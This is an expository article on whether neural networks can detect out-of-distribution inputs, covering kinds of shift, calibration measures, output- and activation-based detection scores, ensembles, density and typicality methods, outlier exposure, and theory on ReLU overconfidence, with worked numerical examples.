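# Whether neural networks can detect that they have left their training distribution

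## What it means for a network to leave its training distribution

A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, and people then use it on inputs outside that set. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, so that a person or a safer program can take over. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives a simple example of the failure it is meant to prevent. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", even when it is shown an airplane. An even split between the two would at least look like doubt, but if the airplane happens to share the features that separated dogs from cats in training, the classifier will answer "dog" with a probability close to 1. This can happen because telling cats from dogs does not require learning what both have that an airplane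 lacks.

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs from which its training data was drawn, along with how often each occurs. An input from that distribution is in-distribution (ID), and an input from a different one is out-of-distribution (OOD). Most models rely on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use will also come from the training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Ordinary use breaks it, and the paper gives the example of people uploading selfies to a food classifier.

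### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct labels are still among those the model has learned. This can happen when rain blurs a camera, or when a hospital buys a new scanner and tumours look different in its images. Statisticians usually also require that the probability of each label given the input stay fixed. Under semantic shift, the inputs are of kinds for which the model has no label, such as an airplane or a selfie given to a cat-dog classifier. A good network should keep answering correctly when the scanner changes, but the cat-dog classifier can only decline to answer because none of its labels is correct.

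The meaning of "semantic shift" varies. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) uses it for changes in a hidden nuisance factor or instruction while the underlying task stays the same. Zhao also lists concept shift, in which the rule linking inputs to answers changes. For example, a question about a tax allowance can read the same before and after parliament changes the allowance, so a score that depends only on the wording could not detect the change.

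Researchers further divide OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a network trained only on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, photographs of dogs are near-OOD and photographs of house numbers are far-OOD.

These definitions do not draw a sharp boundary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose to 2, 3 and 4. No step in that decline marks where the images leave the distribution. At the highest brightness, a dog is so washed out that one can doubt whether the picture should keep its label, and the covariate shift has become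 something like a semantic one. Strictly, only the training examples themselves are ID beyond dispute. Every detection result therefore depends on a convention. Experimenters count the held-out test images of the training dataset as ID and choose another dataset, or a distorted copy, as OOD.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, and acted upon

People who ask whether a network "knows" that an input is beyond what it can handle often treat three questions as one: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and whether the model, or the system around it, acts on either fact.

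Unfamiliarity and error come apart in both directions. The moderately brightened images are unlike anything in the training set, and the network still classified four out of five correctly. Conversely, the same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, and no input could be more familiar than those. Guérin and colleagues went on to simulate a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of a network's errors it would catch. Even on tests with entirely new classes, where every answer to an OOD image is wrong by definition, the median share was below 93%. The rest were errors on familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector lets through. (The exact share depends on how many familiar images the test contains.)

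They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and stop using the OOD label as a target. This is sensible advice for an engineer with labelled test data. But people who must decide, before labels exist, whether last year's error rate still applies need to know whether the new inputs are unfamiliar.

Detecting an unusual input is also separate from acting on the detection. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and flags the image if any value falls outside its usual range in training. The system then rejects the flagged image. If the flag went only to a log file that nobody read, the monitor would be just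 as accurate, but the landing system would still use the runway position from the flagged image.

Rejecting images can also make a system less useful. Dario and colleagues count the safe images that a monitor wrongly rejects as its "availability cost", alongside the dangerous images it filters out and those it misses. Zhao describes the extreme case, a medical classifier that avoids mistakes on images from a new scanner by abstaining on all of them, which makes it useless for those images.

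*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues (2016), put the problem on the agenda of AI safety. They set two goals for a model that learns from one distribution and works on another. It should often perform well on the new distribution, and it should detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings mistranscribe noisy ones with high confidence, and they worried about the same fault in systems that act. They imagined a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap, and a power-grid controller that overloads the grid because it wrongly but confidently registers a shortage. They also warned that a safety check which relies on a trained network can fail without warning under the same shift. More recently, *Bridging Distribution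 Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 1 for cat and 5 for dog give 98% confidence in "dog", and so do logits of −9 and −5, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, with none set aside for "neither", so the model can classify an airplane as a dog with high confidence.

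Low confidence also doesn't reliably show that an input is outside the training distribution. A classifier may split its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" for a photograph that contains both, even if the training data included many such photographs. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from the data, so more examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

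Whether confidence deserves trust is a question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one that is right with probability p whenever its confidence is p, for every p. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions n_m in each bin:

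ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|

Here are ten invented predictions, in bins of width 0.2.

| Prediction | Confidence | Right? | Bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.8–1.0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0.8–1.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | 0.8–1.0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | no | 0.8–1.0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | no | 0.8–1.0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | yes | 0.6–0.8 |
| 7 | 0.70 | yes | 0.6–0.8 |
| 8 | 0.65 | no | 0.6–0.8 |
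| 9 | 0.60 | yes | 0.4–0.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | no | 0.4–0.6 |

(A value on a boundary goes into the lower bin.) The top bin has an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.32. It holds half the predictions, so it contributes 0.16. The middle bin has an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.667. It holds three tenths of the predictions, so it contributes 0.01. The lowest bin has an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, and contributes another 0.01. The ECE is the sum of these contributions, 0.18.

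That ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same predictions give an ECE of 0.33, because several bins now hold a single prediction and their accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Real tests use thousands of predictions, which reduces this effect, but *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists sensitivity to binning among the most frequent complaints about the measure.

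A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence score is useless. Pavlovic's example is a set of ten animals, seven of them cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so the score can't show which three are wrong. The score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. One can measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the table, 16 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance.

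The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The table's Brier score is 0.262. Replacing all ten confidences with 0.6, the overall accuracy, improves the Brier score to 0.24 and the ECE to 0, but reduces discrimination to chance. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) sets the Brier score aside because the paper's aim is a metric for calibration alone. Discrimination usually matters more for deciding which answers to hand to a person, because that decision depends on the ranking. Anyone who reads "90%" as a probability needs calibration. The two can change separately under shift, so a report that calibration has worsened does not show whether the ranking has too.

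### Detection scores and false alarms

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input from the model's outputs or internal activations and compares it with a threshold. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Li and colleagues showed dogs to a network that had learned airplanes, cats and trucks, a score based on distance between internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.537, and the activations for dogs largely overlapped those for cats.

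AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. FPR@95 (false positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means accepted as familiar, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector misses, not a familiar input that it wrongly flags. For 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for scores based on the model's outputs.

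Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are, although their rarity strongly affects what share of a detector's alarms are real in use. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them, 100, are OOD. With an FPR@95 of 60%, the detector accepts 60 of these and catches 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, so only about 7% of its 535 alarms are real. Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD inputs at the same threshold, only 17% of its alarms would be real. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, as they might be in a balanced test, the first detector would catch 2,000 and raise 250 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms would be real. An operator who finds that only 7% of alarms are real will probably stop looking at them, and will then miss even the OOD inputs that the detector catches.

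### What counts as the training distribution of a language model

An image classifier usually has one identifiable training set, but a large language model has several. It first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), then imitates sample answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and then goes through post-training, which often rewards answers that people prefer. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) therefore defines out-of-distribution (OOD) separately for each stage. An input is OOD for a stage if it is sufficiently improbable under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an odd format may be OOD for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. If the model fails on that request, it has probably failed to follow the instruction, and more knowledge of programming would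 not help.

The stages can also interfere with one another. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters and has its own training distribution. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes one such pipeline, reports that prompts from outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the rewards became misleading. The developers restricted that stage to prompts from the reward model's dataset. A mathematics prompt could thus be in distribution for the language model but OOD for the reward model.

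A more basic difficulty is that outsiders often cannot inspect the pretraining data. Zhao describes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources and notes that a broad mixture makes more inputs familiar but also makes it hard to state which inputs it covers. A model may look robust on a test only because the corpus contained something similar.

The training distribution is easier to define when a small model learns from simple text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. A small model trained only on these stories has seen essentially no typos, so the paper controls the degree of shift by misspelling a chosen percentage of words. This defines the shift clearly, but only in a toy setting.

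For a large model, the inputs that can most safely be called out-of-distribution are questions whose answers could not have been in the training data, such as questions about private documents or about events after pretraining ended. Even these fit the definition awkwardly, because the answer is outside the training data but the question may look ordinary. A question about yesterday's election uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, so its text may not score as unusually improbable.

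## How networks are made to score unfamiliar inputs

A detection score can come from a classifier's outputs, from its internal activations, from disagreement among several networks, or from a separate model of which inputs are probable. Researchers can also train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs to improve such a score. Most of the standard scores date from 2015 to 2022, and researchers still compare new methods against them.

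### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and treated inputs with a low value as OOD. This needs nothing beyond the trained classifier. They knew that softmax confidence is unreliable as a probability, since their network for handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a detector only has to rank inputs, and real digits usually got even higher confidence. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

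MSP, like softmax, does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits (6, 1, 0) and another (3, −2, −3). Each of the second image's logits is lower by 3, but both images get a top probability of 0.991.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. For an input x with logits f_1 to f_K, the energy is

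E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

where T is a constant called the temperature, which one can leave at 1. A higher energy marks an input as less familiar. For the first image, the three exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0. Their sum is 407.1, and its natural logarithm is about 6.0. For the second image the sum is 20.3 and the logarithm about 3.0. The energies are therefore −6.0 and −3.0, and any threshold between them separates two images that MSP cannot tell apart.

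With T = 1, the two scores have a simple relation:

log MSP(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit. The logarithm of softmax confidence is the sum of these two, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels, which is why Liu and colleagues call softmax confidence a biased score. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

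Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples because it raises the logit of the correct class. Training tends to have this effect, but the loss does not enforce it, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the energy without changing the softmax probabilities or the loss.

The maximum logit is a still simpler alternative. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommended it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may recognise a dog easily but divide the probability among several breeds. If three breeds each get a logit of 6 and a fourth class gets 0, MSP is only 0.33 and the familiar dog looks OOD. The maximum logit is still 6, and the negative energy is 7.1. The maximum logit also works when an image can carry several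 labels at once, where the network produces no softmax distribution.

Researchers disagree about which information in the logits is useful. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the average logit is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, but that unfamiliar images have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. Its score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the maximum logit and the rest. The logits (6, 1, 0) and (3, −2, −3) both score 5.5 because LogitGap, like softmax, ignores any constant added to every logit. It differs from softmax in how much weight it gives the other classes.

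Li and colleagues still described MSP as highly competitive in 2025, and they use it as their main example of an output score for that reason. However, they object to all output scores, because a low score means only that the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign.

### Scores from internal activations

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from a vector of activations, the network's representation of the input. Two inputs with the same predicted class and confidence can have very different representations, so several scores measure how far a new input's representation lies from those of the training data.

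Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the best-known of these scores. One passes all the training images through the network and records the representation z of each. One then computes the mean μ_c of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the activations vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

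M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The method needs the training data and its labels, but no retraining. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each offset in units of the usual variation in that direction.

Here is an invented example with only two activations. The mean is (−5, 0) for cats and (5, 0) for dogs, and there are equally many of each. Within each class, the two activations vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. Perhaps the first reflects head shape and the second lighting. The table gives four possible inputs. Its last two columns show variants of the score that the following paragraphs explain.

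| Representation | Euclidean distance to nearest class mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance, by class | Label-free version | Relative version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 6) | 6 | 4 | 4.96 | −0.96 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0.15 | 8.85 |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (5, 30) | 30 | 100 | 100.96 | −0.96 |

The input at (5, 6) is a dog in bright light. It lies 6 units from the dog mean, but along the direction in which dogs vary most, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 6² / 3² = 4. The input at (2, 0) is only 3 units from the dog mean, but it has a head shape that dogs almost never have, and its squared distance is 3² / 1² = 9. Euclidean distance would rank the ordinary dog as more unusual than the input at (2, 0).

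Lee and colleagues justified the bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters by a link to softmax. If the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with one covariance for all classes, then the probability of each class given z has exactly the softmax form. The log density of every class contains the same term, −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which reflects how extreme z is, whichever class is nearest. This term cancels in the softmax probabilities, but the Mahalanobis score keeps it.

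The paper adds two refinements. The first is to change an input's pixels slightly before scoring it, in the direction that most improves its score. In the paper's experiments, this tended to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs further. An earlier method, ODIN, adjusted pixels in the same way but used softmax confidence as the score. The second refinement is to compute the distance at several layers and take a weighted sum, because earlier layers sometimes separate the two groups better than the last.

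If labels are missing, one can fit a single Gaussian to all the representations together. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use this version on pretrained networks whose weights they leave unchanged:

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_all⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ and Σ_all are the mean and covariance of the whole dataset. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ_all keeps it invertible. In the example, μ is (0, 0), and the variances are 26 and 9, because the first activation now includes the distance between cats and dogs. The point halfway between the classes scores 0, the most familiar score possible, although almost no training examples lie near it. Whether this matters in practice depends on how the network arranges its representations.

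The class-based distance has a weakness of its own. It adds up contributions from every direction, and in most of them an unfamiliar image may look perfectly ordinary. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on images from CIFAR-10. The two groups differed clearly along the 120 directions of greatest variance. The remaining directions did not separate them, but contributed enough to the sum to hide much of the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the label-free distance from each class distance before taking the minimum:

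RM(x) = min_c [M_c(z) − M_all(z)]

Directions in which all classes look alike then cancel out of the score. In the table, lighting no longer affects the score, so the scores of the bright dog at (5, 6) and the odd head at (2, 0) are further apart than before. The correction suits near-OOD inputs, for which Ren and colleagues designed it. But in this example it misses the far-OOD input at (5, 30), which is ten standard deviations brighter than any typical dog yet gets the same relative score as the ordinary dog.

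Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier's representations statistically and found that those of each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their method stores the representation of every training image, divides each by its length, and does the same for the new input. They found this division essential because raw distances from an ordinary classifier worked poorly. The score is the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest stored neighbour, with k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first keeps one stray training image from making its surroundings look familiar. Once the network is trained, the method needs no labels, but it has to keep and search all the stored representations.

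As with the output scores, one can set the threshold from familiar data alone. Researchers still use these distances as baselines. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) compares its method with Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, and ViM, a score that combines representations with logits. All of these measure distance in a space that the network learned for another purpose, so no choice of distance will separate inputs whose representations overlap, as those of dogs and cats largely did in the test by Li and colleagues.

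### Disagreement between models

Several networks can fit the same training data equally well and still make different predictions on other inputs. Their disagreement on a new input gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian inference uses the training data to produce a probability distribution over possible weights, called the posterior, and a prediction should average over it. Computing that average exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so people approximate it with a few networks.

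Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the hidden units at each step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time and runs the same input many times, with a different random subset of units each time. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

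*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists earlier work that disputes whether the method is Bayesian, finds it very sensitive to the dropout settings, or finds that it poorly matches more exact posteriors. The method is sensitive because the engineer chooses what fraction of units to drop, usually to improve accuracy, and this choice also changes how much the runs differ. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the subnetworks also share their weights and stay close to one solution, so they tend to agree too much far from the training data.

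A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks, each starting from different random weights and seeing the full training set in a different random order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make ensembles vary, gave worse results in the paper's experiments. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting weights already made the networks differ enough.

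Training, storing and running five networks takes five times as much compute and memory as using one. Some variants reduce this by sharing most of the weights between members, but Gillis and Trappenberg reported that the members of one popular variant, BatchEnsemble, computed nearly identical functions. In 2026 they described full deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates and Monte Carlo dropout as a widely used baseline.

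An ensemble still needs a formula that turns several predictions into one score. The usual choice starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even split. If M networks give the predictions p_1 to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average of the individual networks' uncertainties, which people read as aleatoric. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which people read as epistemic. It is zero when the networks agree exactly. Here are four cases with two networks that classify cats and dogs.

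| Network 1 (cat, dog) | Network 2 (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The ensemble's confidence can't distinguish the first three rows, because the average prediction in each is an even split, but the decomposition can. The first row fits a photograph that contains both animals, and the second fits an image for which the training data didn't lead the two networks to the same answer. In the last row, both networks have learned the same features and confidently label an airplane a dog. Their disagreement is zero, and training them separately doesn't guarantee that they would disagree.

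The third row illustrates a problem with the formula. The networks predict different animals, but with so little confidence that the epistemic part almost vanishes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the algebra but argues that neither term is a suitable measure of the uncertainty it is named after. One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two predictions, over all pairs of networks. It responds more strongly to disagreement, but it has no upper limit, so one network that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the score. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the type of model and the inputs available to it. A blurred photograph may leave the label uncertain for any network given only that photograph, while an image from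 a second camera would remove the uncertainty.

Even so, the entropy split is still common. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) presents it as a popular approach, in the same finite-ensemble form.

### Density and typicality

The scores described so far use classifiers or representations learned for other tasks. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the inputs, p(x), and its negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), can serve directly as a detection score. Training the model requires examples of familiar inputs but no labels.

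For text, the usual form is perplexity. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}))

If a text's three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of 4. If the same three probabilities repeat over six tokens, the text's probability falls to 1/4096, but its perplexity is still 4. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, n, keeps long texts from looking unfamiliar just because they are long.

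*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) points out that a classifier's confidence depends mostly on features that correlate with the label, while a density score such as perplexity depends on the whole text, including its background. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell positive from negative film reviews and receives a glowing review of a restaurant. The praise may make the classifier confident, while the words about food may raise the perplexity. Whether it is useful to flag the review as unfamiliar depends on the purpose, since the classifier may well have the sentiment right.

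Li and colleagues also note that a low density p(x) does not determine the probability that an input is OOD given what it looks like, because that probability depends on how likely other sources are to produce the input. In practice, generative models sometimes assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

Typicality scores address this last problem. In many dimensions, the most probable point can be unlike any sample. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, at a distance of about √100 = 10 from the centre.

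The score-curvature statistic detects such points. *SCOPED* (2025) introduced it, and Barkley and colleagues apply it to the representations of pretrained networks. Its first ingredient is the gradient of the log density, s(z) = ∇ log p(z), which statisticians call the score (a different meaning from "detection score"). It points towards higher density. The second is the curvature, κ(z), the negative sum of the second derivatives of log p along each dimension. The statistic is

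T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖² / d. With d = 100, a typical sample at distance 10 from the centre has T = 1. The centre has T = 0, and a point at distance 20 has T = 4. Both the centre and the point at distance 20 are atypical, but only the latter has an unusually low density.

Real representations don't follow a standard Gaussian, and nobody has a formula for their density. Barkley and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and in doing so learns the gradient of the log density at each level of noise. Their procedure, ReSCOPED, has four steps:

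1. Pass unlabelled familiar inputs through the pretrained network and record their representations.
2. Train a small diffusion model, of about 8 million parameters, on those representations. This takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor.
3. Compute T for each familiar input at one fixed noise level, estimating the curvature with a random-vector method that avoids working out every second derivative.
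4. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of these values. A new input is suspicious if its T falls where the curve is low, on either side.

The last step is necessary because values for familiar inputs need not cluster around 1 when the data are not Gaussian. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, the check adds about 5.4 milliseconds, and it can run before the model starts writing its answer. The procedure uses no labels, but its noise level was chosen by testing how well it separated house numbers from photographs of faces, with one dataset known to be familiar and the other unfamiliar. A broad range of noise levels reportedly works about equally well, so the exact choice matters less.

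### Training with outliers

One can also show the classifier unfamiliar things during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first term rewards the network for predicting the correct label y on familiar inputs x. The second averages over outliers x′ from an auxiliary dataset and is smallest when the network gives each of the K classes the same probability. If a cat-dog classifier gives an airplane probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, the second term is 1.97. If the probabilities are 0.5 each, it falls to its minimum of 0.69. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a weight λ of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text so that accuracy on familiar inputs barely changed. At test time, they use MSP as before.

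The outliers don't have to match the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive later. For classifiers of small photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, as outliers, after removing the images that also appeared in the familiar datasets. A house-number classifier trained with these outliers could also flag emojis. But the outliers had to be varied. When they were familiar images with added noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

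The same idea works with other scores. For a generative model, Hendrycks and colleagues penalise any outlier whose likelihood comes too close to that of a familiar input. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the energy. They choose two limits, m_in and m_out, and add the penalty

E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

to push familiar inputs below the first limit and outliers above the second. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, this acts directly on the gap in energy and does not force an even split among the classes.

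In the cat-dog case, the ideal output for an airplane after outlier exposure is an even split, 50% cat and 50% dog. That is also a good output for a photograph of an animal that could be either, so a person who sees only the output cannot tell the two situations apart. An extra class for "none of these" removes the ambiguity. With K + 1 outputs, the network can give the airplane a high probability of belonging to no known class and still divide its probability between cat and dog for the unclear animal. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) trains the extra class on outliers with the ordinary classification loss, so the method adds one output to the network but needs no new loss weight such as λ. The probability of the extra class is the detection score.

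But the network learns whatever distinguishes the extra class's training examples, and later unfamiliar inputs may not resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

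## What theory says can and cannot be detected

The extra class might have caught the hamsters and mice if its examples had been better chosen, but other failures do not depend on the choice of examples. Researchers have proved that some follow from a network's architecture, and others from the task of recognising inputs that nobody supplied in advance. All these proofs need assumptions, and much of the dispute is about whether real networks and data meet them.

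### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. These units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, and each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this fact to prove that softmax confidence tends to 1 as an input moves ever farther in almost any direction.

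Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it eventually stays in one. In that region the logits are αVx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed, so the gap between any two logits is a constant plus a multiple of α. Unless two logits tie for the fastest growth, one outgrows all the others and its softmax probability approaches 1.

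Suppose a cat-dog classifier's logit gap in favour of "dog" is 0.5 times the distance along some ray. With two classes, its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which is 0.62 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20, whatever the input looks like. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only moves these values ten times farther out, to 0.62 at distance 10 and 0.993 at distance 100. Letting the classifier decline low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because its confidence is high.

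The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones. It requires that no region's V contain two identical rows, a condition Hein and colleagues expect almost any normally trained network to meet. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, which is a more serious restriction. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the ray may leave the set of possible images long before confidence gets near 1. A network that reads unscaled sensor values is not protected from high confidence in this way.

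The proof also covers only softmax confidence, so other signals in the same network may still work. Because the last layer's weights are fixed, its logits can grow without limit only if its input activations do too. The Mahalanobis distance of those activations from the training data then also grows, and flags the input. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues could miss the input because it discards the length of the activation vector.

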